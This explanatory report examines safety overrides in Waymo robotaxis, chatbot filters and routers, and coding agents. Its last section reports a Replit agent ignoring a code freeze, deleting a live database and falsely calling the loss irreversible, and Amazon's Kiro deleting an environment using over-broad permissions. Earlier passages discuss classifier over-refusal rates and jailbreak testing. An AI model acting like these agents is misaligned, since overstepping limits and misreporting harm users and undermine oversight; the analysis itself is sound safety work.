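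A command can have a recent time stamp even if it was calculated from old information, so the age limit should run from the moment the sensors took their readings. Before it takes over, the ADS has to make a new estimate of the vehicle's position, speed and steering angle, and of the traffic around it. Its first command should be close to what the vehicle is already doing, so that the switch does not jerk the wheel. Even a current estimate can be wrong, as when Cruise's robotaxi misjudged where it had hit a pedestrian and started moving again.

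An ADS has to shut down safely at the vehicle's current speed and position. Switching it off in a parked car is harmless, but a car halfway through a lane change still needs something to steer and brake it. One solution is to store a short stopping manoeuvre in a separate controller and update it continuously, so that the vehicle can carry it out if the main software fails. TuSimple's framework similarly required essential functions of its driverless trucks, such as lane keeping, to remain available until the truck had stopped completely. The company said it had introduced faults to test whether the truck stayed stable while switching to backup components, a method covered in a later section.

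The same diagnostic check may need different consequences before and after the ADS takes over. Engineers can make the check very strict before the system is engaged, because a false alarm then only means that the safety driver keeps driving. Once the ADS is driving an empty car, an immediate shutdown after a false alarm may cause a crash, so a doubtful result should make the car slow down or begin a controlled stop, with the steering still working.

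## Waymo, 2025–2026: closed roads, floods, school buses and dark traffic lights

In Fremont and Tucson, control passed to something that was not ready to take it. Waymo's recent recalls mostly concern cars whose ADS was working and stayed in control throughout. The ADS could respond cautiously in several ways, such as stopping, slowing down or getting out of another vehicle's way, and it selected the wrong one.

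Waymo had issued six recalls by June 2026, according to Parks, in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. The earliest dealt with towed vehicles and with low-speed collisions involving chains, gates and utility poles. Two more followed in November. The five since December 2025 are:

| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E-084 | December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped for a school bus, then drove on too early | Software update, November 2025 |
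| 26E-026 | May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for a flooded lane but did not stop | In development when Waymo filed |
| 26E-035 | June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Software update, June 2026 |
| 26E-086 | November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | In development |
| Manual traffic control | November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for an officer's hand signals | Software update, November 2026 |

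The first three vehicle counts come from Waymo's filings with NHTSA. The November count comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which reports that each recall appears to cover the whole fleet. Press figures vary. Parks rounds the June count to 4,000, and The Machine Record, an online register of robot incidents, cites a report that gave the June count of 3,871 for the November recalls.

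### Into the construction zone

Waymo launched freeway rides in November 2025. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 events from the following spring. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing a lane and into freeway lanes with active construction. A Bay Area rider quoted by SFist (2026) wrote that the car "sped up to highway speeds through construction trucks, police chased us".

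Waymo says the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs. It attributes the Bay Area events to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to not recognising the construction zone, or to both. An invented example shows how closely the two are linked. Suppose a planner gives each option a penalty and picks the lowest. Braking hard behind a slow truck scores 8, because the traffic behind might hit the car. Driving into a lane that is certainly closed scores 20, but the software puts the chance that this lane is closed at only 30%:

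> penalty for entering the lane = 0.3 × 20 = 6, which is less than 8

The car therefore drives between the cones. If better recognition raised the estimate to 90%, the penalty would rise to 18. Giving closed lanes a higher priority, with a full penalty of 40, would raise it to 12. Either change would keep the car out, and an outside observer could not tell which number had been wrong. A closed lane also has little traffic, so software designed to keep away from other vehicles may favor it.

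Making the closure absolute would cause a different problem, because an empty closed lane may be the best place to go if a lorry is about to hit the car. A workable ranking would let the car cross the cones only to escape an imminent collision, and then make it slow down at once because there may be people on foot.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix events until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. It restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, after the Bay Area events. The software update, which it began installing on 16 June, improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority relative to other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detects that it may be in such a zone, which can help when recognition is too poor to confirm one. Waymo also made its remote staff better able to help a car that had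 entered a zone. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the update.

### Closed lanes again

Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents after the update, between 1 October and 6 November 2026. On 6 November Waymo updated the software again to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes closed off with cones.

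The next day, by Rivers's account, a Waymo tried to overtake police running a rolling roadblock. Californians call this a traffic break, Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*. A patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, which clears the road ahead for a crew to remove debris or deal with a crash. The robotaxi briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. Waymo's June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. Traffic breaks happen on open roads, so that improvement may not have applied.

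Hogan argues that no written rule covers a traffic break and that drivers handle one by common sense. That is partly true, but "do not overtake a police car that is blocking the road" would be a fairly easy rule to write. It would also have to take priority over whatever makes the car go round slow vehicles.

The California DMV then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The DMV had added new enforcement tools to its rules in April, according to a hearing paper from the California State Assembly (2026). Waymo stopped freeway driving across the country the week after the ban and filed both recalls on 19 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)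 reports that the company was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem.

By then Waymo had made three corrections: the April measures, the June update and the 6 November update. New entries followed each one. The later cases may have had different causes, and Waymo was probably driving more freeway miles by autumn. Still, the sequence suggests that Waymo had no reliable way to test a correction against the variety of real road closures before it put cars back on freeways.

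Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents, but eleven entries are too few to be reassuring on their own. Even if each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, all eleven would end without one about 5% of the time.

### Slowing for a flood

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit came to a section too deeply flooded to drive through. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. The report describes this as a general fault on "higher speed roadways", where a car might slow for such water without stopping.

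Waymo does not explain why its software slowed the cars instead of stopping them. The fault was limited to faster roads, so the software may have factored in the danger of stopping in front of fast traffic. The hard-braking crashes at Cruise and Zoox show that this danger is real. But it depends on whether anyone is close behind, which a robotaxi can observe. The depth of muddy water is harder to judge, because the sensors may detect only the surface.

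Slowing down makes sense as the first half of a response. With gentle braking of 3 m/s², a car needs about 53 metres to stop from 40 mph and less than 8 metres from 15 mph:

> 17.9² ÷ (2 × 3) ≈ 53 m
>
> 6.7² ÷ (2 × 3) ≈ 7.5 m

A slower car can therefore get much closer before it has to decide. If it still can't tell how deep the water is and its default is to drive on, it may enter a flood. On most roads it is better for the default to be stopping, even though the car will sometimes stop with its hazard lights on when the road is only wet.

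On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving at times and in places where faster roads had a higher risk of flooding. This interim remedy made the cars less likely to encounter deep water but did not change how they would respond to it, so a car could still drive into a flood in an unexpected place. In its May filing, Waymo wrote that it was developing the final remedy, and NHTSA told the company to submit an amended report describing it.

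### Two rules about the same bus

The school-bus recall gives the clearest account of two responses in conflict. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software had features to keep its cars from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its arm out.

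The features for clearing the way already existed, but the fault appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, when the car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes classified it as impeding a priority vehicle and activated the old response, which was dangerous in that situation. A test of the new prediction method by itself could easily have missed this, because even a more accurate predictor can change how often a later rule triggers.

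Waymo traced the first known event to 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed an urgent correction so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped for a bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

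In the filing Waymo points out that the sensors and software for avoiding people "remained fully functional" while its cars passed the buses. That reduces the risk, but a child can step out from in front of a bus, where the sensors may have no view. Suppose the car is doing 20 mph, the child appears 5 metres ahead, and the car takes 0.3 seconds to react before braking at 7 m/s². It covers 2.7 metres before the brakes come on and has 2.3 metres left:

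> impact speed = √(8.9² − 2 × 7 × 2.3) ≈ 6.9 m/s, or about 15 mph

At 5 mph the same car would stop in about a metre. Remaining stopped protects a child the sensors cannot see, and no collision-avoidance function can do that.

### Did the school-bus update work?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 2025, when Waymo reported that every affected car had the software update (Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential (Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026)). The Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools six. Waymo replied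 that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

The update may have helped even though most incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, from mid-September to mid-November 2025, and nearly a year had passed since. That year included about 36 school weeks, so the weekly rate could have fallen by up to three quarters and most incidents would still have come after the update. Waymo's statement weakens this explanation. If the incidents stopped when the citations did, the later ones all fell within about 16 school weeks, and the weekly rate can have dropped by no more than roughly half. These estimates ignore growth in the fleet and assume that people reported incidents equally readily throughout, though publicity probably made them more willing to report.

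Alternatively, Waymo may have corrected one cause and left others. NHTSA opened its first investigation after a Waymo car came from a side street to the right of a school bus and did not stay stopped, according to the agency's letter to the company (NHTSA). A car in that position has to determine which way the bus is facing and whether its signals apply, and an error there would be unrelated to clearing the way. The query is meant to establish what caused the later incidents. The NTSB is also investigating the school-bus incidents.

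### When the officer disappears from view

The November recall on manual traffic control followed a collision in which a Waymo was obeying an officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal reports that the company completed the update on 6 November, two weeks before announcing the recall.

The car probably dropped the officer's instruction when it lost sight of the officer and went back to obeying the traffic light, though Waymo's public statements do not confirm this. Because an officer's signal outranks the light, the software should have latched the stop, holding it until a release condition was met, as some run-time assurance designs do. For an officer, that condition is a wave to proceed, and for a school bus, it is the lights going off and the arm retracting. In both recalls, the car stopped correctly and then moved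 too soon.

A latched stop needs a way to be released, because the officer may have left. A time limit is simple but will sometimes release the car while the danger remains. Asking a remote human to check is safer for a single car, if someone is free to answer.

### Dark traffic lights, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled at intersections. Waymo explained in a blog post a few days later that its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. Sometimes, however, a car sends a request for remote staff to confirm its interpretation of the situation. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in these requests. Staff fell behind, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

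No single request was unreasonable. Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its service was young, and a few extra seconds at an occasional broken light cost very little. The difficulty was that one event prompted many cars to ask at once. Some invented numbers show how quickly a queue builds. Twenty people who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary evening 10 a minute arrive and nobody waits. In a power cut 60 a minute arrive:

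> backlog after 15 minutes = (60 − 40) × 15 = 300 cars
>
> wait for the newest request = 300 ÷ 40 = 7.5 minutes

The queue cannot grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests, but each waiting car is stopped at or near a junction. Hiring enough staff for the worst case would leave most of them idle nearly all the time.

Waymo responded by telling its cars when there is a power cut in the area, so that they can cross dark signals more decisively. This reduces the number of requests to staff, and it makes sense where the car already has a sound rule to follow. It also removes a human check when streets are most disordered, so the four-way-stop behaviour has to work well without it. Waymo could keep more of the check by having staff respond first to cars that are blocking a junction, and by having cars that have waited too long pull over to the kerb if the way is clear.

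Koopman's proposal that a robotaxi should wait for human approval before moving after a collision is less exposed to this problem, because collisions seldom happen to many cars in the same minute, though an earthquake would be an exception. Road closures fall in between. Seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May, and Waymo's June remedy relies on remote staff to help in such cases.

### What the filings leave out

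Waymo rarely states in its filings which part of the software was learned. NHTSA's form has a field headed "Description of the cause", and Waymo left it blank in the school-bus, flood and construction-zone reports. The descriptions of the defects give some clues:

- In the school-bus recall, the changed method for predicting other road users was probably a learned component, as such models usually are. The features for clearing the way look more like hand-written rules, but Waymo does not say so.
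- In the construction-zone recall, recognising cones and signs is usually a learned task. The wrong priority could have been a number that an engineer chose or a preference that a model acquired from its training data.
- In the flood recall, there is no indication either way.

Waymo's published design combines a learned driving model with a layer that checks its output, so a wrong priority could have come from either. The source affects how much to trust a correction. An engineer can change a hand-written priority directly and work out which situations the change affects. A learned preference usually has to be changed by retraining, and only testing can show whether the new behaviour extends to closures that were not in the training data. The return of closed-lane incidents in October is equally consistent with a learned preference that had changed only for familiar layouts and with a rule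 that relied on poor recognition.

### Set against the mileage

Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, and the company says they are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. The comparison is Waymo's own, but an advantage that large would remain even if the human benchmark were substantially wrong. None of the recalls described here involved a reported death, and only the one on manual traffic control followed a collision.

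But crash statistics do not capture most of these incidents. A car that passes a stopped school bus or drives through a work zone without hitting anyone leaves the crash rate unchanged. Rates per mile are also a poor measure, as they were for TuSimple's restart fault. The 13 spring events and 11 autumn ones come to about one per 8 million miles of all driving, but Waymo has carried passengers on freeways for only about a year. Rates per closure encountered and per stopped school bus would be far more informative. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the school bus recall, but the filing does not give the figures.

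The incidents also came in clusters, with five cars on one day in April, seven on one in May and three on one in November. A closure that misleads one Waymo car is likely to mislead the next because the cars run much the same software, whereas the next human driver may well read correctly a row of cones that the last one misread. If Waymo reacts quickly, it can use the first car's entry into a closed lane to warn the rest of the fleet.

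## Filters and routers around language models

Unlike a car's overrides, which act on brakes and steering, a chatbot's act on text. When one activates, the user may get a refusal, an error message, a link to an official website or an answer from a different model. Most failures therefore leave the user with a wrong answer or no answer. But if the user is in a mental health crisis or wants help with a weapon or a cyberattack, an override that fails to activate could contribute to deaths.

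### The layers

Companies put several kinds of control around a chat model:

| Layer | How it works | Fixed or learned? | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter | Searches the text for listed words or names | Fixed | A blocked or interrupted reply |
| Safety classifier | Scores how likely the text is to be harmful | Learned score, fixed threshold | A refusal or a switch to another model |
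| Hidden instructions | Add the company's text to the user's request | Written by people, followed by the learned policy | A different answer |
| Router | Selects the model that answers | Often learned | An answer from another model |

A word filter is a hard-coded override in the strict sense, and an engineer can read the list to find out what it blocks. A safety classifier is a second trained model. It gives each text x a score s(x), which a fixed rule compares with a threshold t:

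> allow the text, if s(x) < t
>
> block or reroute it, otherwise

The only hard-coded part of the filter is the comparison between the classifier's score and the threshold t. An engineer who knows t still can't predict which sentences the system will block, because that depends on what the classifier learned. Lowering t blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and reducing both errors at once requires a better classifier. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that some content had got past its filters because a classifier rated it as less severe than it was, and that the company was adjusting the thresholds.

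Hidden instructions are weaker controls than filters or routers. A model has learned to follow them but can still ignore them, so they influence the learned policy without overriding it.

Products often combine these layers. In February 2024, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Anthropic would add a "classifier and rules engine" to its chatbot, Claude, to identify election questions from US users. Claude would then redirect those users to TurboVote, a voting information site run by the nonpartisan Democracy Works. Presumably the system used a learned model to recognise the questions and a fixed rule to redirect users.

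A filter can check the request before the model starts or check the reply as it appears on the screen. Checking the reply catches harmful answers to innocent-looking questions, but the user may already have read half the answer before the filter stops it.

### The names ChatGPT would not print

In late November 2024, people who asked ChatGPT "Who is David Mayer?" saw it start to answer, then erase the text and display an error message. Users soon found a handful of other names with the same effect, according to news reports collected in the AI Incident Database. The programmer Willison lists Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*.

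Willison also notes that OpenAI's API, which developers use to access its models from their own software, was unaffected, so the models could produce the names and the block was somewhere in the consumer app. OpenAI said that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer" and that it had corrected the error, but it did not describe the tool. The app failed in the same way for a few exact names, which suggests a fixed list, since a trained classifier would probably have been less consistent.

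The other names stayed blocked after that correction, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. OpenAI would not discuss them individually, but said that ChatGPT might withhold information about some people to protect their privacy. Several of those people had complained that ChatGPT made false claims about them. Turley, a law professor, wrote that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him and cited a newspaper article that did not exist, 404 Media reported. Hood, an Australian mayor, had settled a similar complaint with OpenAI. But complaints do not fully explain the list, because ChatGPT printed Mark Walters's name normally when reporters tried it, even though he had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023.

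A block of this kind is more reliable than retraining, which only makes a model less likely to repeat a false accusation. A filter that stops every reply containing the name also stops every reply containing the accusation. But because the filter matches only the name, it affects everyone called Jonathan Turley and every harmless document that mentions the name. The fallback made this worse by ending the whole reply, when ChatGPT could have declined to discuss the person and completed the rest of the task.

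The harm was small. Users lost some answers, and the people on the list became harder to look up, though some of them may have preferred that to the earlier false statements.

In a later false activation, ChatGPT warned that links to WinRed, a Republican fundraising platform, might be unsafe, but gave no such warning for ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns* (2026). OpenAI blamed a technical glitch. A one-sided error in an election year could cost a party donations, and it damages trust even if donations don't fall.

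### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of people of colour in Nazi-era German uniforms, The New York Times reported. It also produced similarly false images of America's founders. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in a company blog post the next day. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players may well want variety. The tuning did not account for requests where such a range was clearly wrong. Separately, the model had become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless requests.

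In this report's terms, the adjustment for variety lacked a working monitor, and the refusals were ordinary false activations. Google wanted variety unless the request specified a person or a historical setting, but Gemini applied the adjustment without reliably checking for these exceptions.

Many commentators at the time thought that hidden instructions added words about ethnicity and gender to users' requests. The pictures are consistent with that, but Raghavan wrote only of "tuning", which could also mean further training. As with Waymo's wrong priorities, the fix depends on the cause. Google could have deleted an instruction in minutes, but it would have had to retrain the model to change a learned preference.

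Google chose a fallback that blocked accurate pictures of people along with the false ones. It began restoring the feature about six months later with a new image model. The false pictures offended many people, though they probably didn't deceive many, because the errors that drew attention were obvious. A subtler error about a less familiar period could have misled a student.

### OpenAI reroutes sensitive conversations

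OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that sent easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower reasoning model. The company said it trained the router on signals such as when users switched models, so the router was itself learned. The router failed for part of the first day. The models had not changed, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the failure had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

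A month later, OpenAI announced that it would also route conversations to a reasoning model when its system detected signs of acute distress, regardless of which model the user had selected. The parents of a teenager who had died by suicide had sued the company in August, and OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

In late September, complaints spread among subscribers who had chosen an older model, GPT-4o, and found that another model was answering some of their messages. Many objected to the switch itself, and others to not being told. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the system switched models one message at a time when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. He did not say how many of the switched messages had needed a different model.

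Most of the messages that were switched to another model probably contained no signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained such signs, explicit or implicit. If a classifier caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged one in 200 of the rest, then out of 100,000 messages it would correctly switch 45 and wrongly switch about 500. The false alarms outnumber the correct switches because the messages it is meant to catch are so rare, which is also why a very accurate collision monitor can produce mostly false alarms.

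That ratio is easier to accept here than in a car, because the user still gets an answer. The answer may also be better where it matters most. In a comparison OpenAI ran itself, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations, depending on the type of conversation. The comparison covered the quality of the replies but not the accuracy of the detection.

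For users who were not in distress, the harm was an unwanted change of tone and the loss of a choice they had paid for. A missed activation could lead to a death, which justifies a sensitive threshold but not making users ask which model had replied. A notice on each switched message would have resolved much of the complaint, though it might also make a distressed person feel watched.

### One in three voting answers

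Before the November 2026 US midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The questions were Google autocomplete suggestions, used verbatim, and covered 63 close races as well as voting rules. Gardner (2026) reports the results for an October sample in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to the polls on the wrong day or skip a required step.

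Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that an earlier study had a worse overall figure, with nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. Because that study also counted incomplete answers, the two figures do not show an improvement.

Anthropic told NPR in November that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface.

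Anthropic's explanation is plausible in principle. Claude's election measures include banners beside its answers that direct users to TurboVote, whereas developers using the API get only the model and the tools they switch on. ChatGPT's block on certain names also affected the app but not the API. Chatbot companies have used this defence before. When a 2024 study found many errors in election answers, Meta said its public product would have been more accurate than the API the researchers had used, and Google said Gemini might perform differently through an API, VOA reported.

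Web search is probably the most important safeguard, since a model's training data cannot contain a deadline that changed last month. In Anthropic's test, which used more than 600 variations of midterm questions, two Claude models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. If Claude had searched that often in October, at most 8% of its answers would have relied on training data alone. Even if all of those were wrong, they would account for less than a quarter of the errors. So either search was off for much of the nonprofit's test, which would be consistent with Anthropic's explanation, or Claude searched and still gave wrong answers.

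If the web results really were comparable, the inactive safeguards were not the main cause. However, Gardner's summary gives no separate figures for the two interfaces, so the size of any difference is unknown. A banner would not have changed the count anyway, because it leaves the wrong answer in place beside the link.

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a stronger design that adds registration deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works to ChatGPT's answers. A fixed source of facts that officials help to maintain is well suited to questions with one correct answer. ChatGPT's lower error rate does not prove that the design works, because OpenAI announced only on 20 October that the integration was live.

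Of the four cases, this one probably harms ordinary users the most. Most people can recognise a false picture of a Nazi soldier, but a voter who asks for a deadline usually does not know the right one. Nobody has counted how many people relied on a wrong answer or failed to vote because of it.

### Claude Fable 5 and its weaker substitute

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Fable 5 adds a set of classifiers, which Anthropic describes as "separate AI systems". When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing one), an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The app notifies the user when this happens.

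The monitor is learned, but the switch to the fallback model appears to be a fixed rule. This fallback is milder than a refusal because a less capable model still answers the dangerous request.

Anthropic said that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The launch announcement does not separate justified diversions from mistaken ones, so the 5% figure is only an upper limit on the share of sessions with a mistaken diversion.

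According to Silicon Canals, tests by The Verge and Business Insider soon showed Fable 5 diverting "What are mitochondria" and questions about mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported diversions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, when the only input was "Hello".

These errors have different causes. Anthropic had chosen to divert most requests related to biology and chemistry because it was no longer sure that blocking a narrow list of weapons questions was enough. The mitochondria question is about biology, so the classifier worked as Anthropic intended, and the error came from a category that was too broad. The greeting had nothing to do with biology, but Claude Code sends the model more than the user's typed words, including instructions and often project details. At an institute that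 models disease, that material could plausibly have triggered the classifier. A better classifier might let the greeting through, but the mitochondria question needs a narrower policy.

An average over all sessions also doesn't show which users are most affected. If 3% of sessions concern biology and Fable 5 diverts every one of them, the overall figure stays below 5%, but biologists hardly get to use the model they pay for. Anthropic planned to give a small number of life scientists access without the biology filter.

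The diversions also hindered independent testing. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Scores that include answers from Opus 4.8 measure a mixture of the two models.

Most users just got a somewhat weaker answer, but the harm to a vaccine researcher could be slower work, and such delays are hard to observe. The benefit was protection from misuse, for which Anthropic published some evidence. Outside testers in a paid programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general method of defeating the filters, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

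Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected harmless requests to trigger fewer diversions as testing continued. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describes the aim as making sure that safety and security measures keep up with development.

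In June, Anthropic had called the same family of safeguards robust enough for general release. The two positions are compatible, because a missed activation does more damage when the model behind the filter is more capable. Without changing the classifier, Anthropic could reduce missed activations only by lowering the threshold, which would divert still more harmless requests. The pause gives it time to improve the classifier instead, but it withholds the new models from everyone, including the large majority who would never have triggered a filter.

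### How often filters stop harmless requests

Published rates vary by a factor of several hundred, mostly because they measure different things:

| Test | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January 2025 | Extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations | 0.38 percentage points |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Refusals in ordinary traffic | 0.05% |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Sessions with at least one diversion, justified or not | Under 5% |
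| Gardner, October 2026, English | Voting questions that got a refusal, an error or no answer | 14% |
| Gardner, October 2026, Spanish | The same questions in Spanish | 32% |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's papers on constitutional classifiers, which the company trains on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The 2025 version was designed mainly to stop help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In a test with 10,000 machine-written attempts to get round the model's safeguards, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by about 19 in 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The 2026 version reduced refusals by 87% and needed much less computing power.

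At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a sample of 5,000 would contain only two or three refusals, so measuring such a filter requires far more traffic. These low rates do not apply to Fable 5, whose classifiers cover most of biology and chemistry and much of cybersecurity.

Gardner's figures are the most recent and come from outside the companies. They cover whole products and include technical errors as well as refusals, so they don't isolate the effect of classifiers. The gap between languages is still informative because the questions were the same. Spanish-speaking voters were more than twice as likely as English-speaking voters to get no answer, which an English-only test would have missed.

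Ordinary traffic is a lenient test of a filter, since most of it is nowhere near a forbidden subject. XSTest, a set of questions published by Röttger and colleagues in 2023, contains 250 safe requests worded to resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. It also includes 200 unsafe requests for contrast, because a filter that allowed everything would pass the first part perfectly. A high refusal rate on the safe requests is a poor guide to an average user's experience, but a much better one to that of a nurse or a security engineer.

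The most useful figure for Fable 5 would be the percentage of diverted requests in each subject that a human reviewer judged harmless. Anthropic has the data to calculate this because it keeps the model's traffic for 30 days, partly to identify false positives.

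## Software agents and limits that were not enforced

A coding agent is software that writes and changes programs. Its user might tell it not to touch the live database. If the agent has a password that lets it change that database, it may do so anyway, because only the model's training makes it follow the instruction.

An instructed limit is one stated to the model in words, which it can ignore just as a chatbot can ignore its hidden instructions. An enforced limit is a permission check in a program outside the model, which refuses the command whatever the model produces. Only the enforced limit is a hard-coded override. The difference matters more as use grows. Suppose an agent breaks an instruction once in 100,000 commands, and 10,000 users each run 100 commands a day:

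> 10,000 × 100 ÷ 100,000 = 10 breaches a day

### Replit, July 2025: a freeze in words

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, an online programming platform. Tom's Hardware reported that by the eighth day he had complained of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", though he still seemed positive about the tool. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

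Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", a ban on changes to live systems. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) describes instructions not to change any code without permission. None of the published accounts mentions a fixed check between the agent and the database. The agent had enough access to delete live data, and its commands ran. Lemkin had some warning, since he wrote that the agent had been "constantly ignoring code freezes".

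The agent told Lemkin that the deletion was irreversible. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway and recovered the data, according to a blog post by Vanlightly. As The Stack pointed out, Replit's quick-start guide already explained that a rollback reverses database changes. A checkpoint stored outside the model was the safeguard that worked, though the agent's false statement nearly kept Lemkin from using it. On a busy live system, a rollback also discards every legitimate change made since the checkpoint.

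Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised. The Stack raised questions about Lemkin's account, but Replit did not deny the deletion. Replit's changes included separating databases and making rollback safer, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. With separate databases, an agent that ignores a freeze during development destroys only test data.

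### Kiro, December 2025: a sign-off that never triggered

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, let the company's coding agent Kiro change a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard. The Financial Times relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

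Amazon disputes this account and blames "misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one region, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It adds any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem.

By most accounts, a fixed check existed. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people but had the permissions of the engineer operating it. Those permissions were broader than intended, so Kiro could act without triggering the sign-off, according to Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro by default "requests authorisation before taking any action", as quoted in *Tech giant blames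 ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. It is unclear whether Kiro asked this engineer for authorisation and, if it did, whether the engineer approved the deletion.

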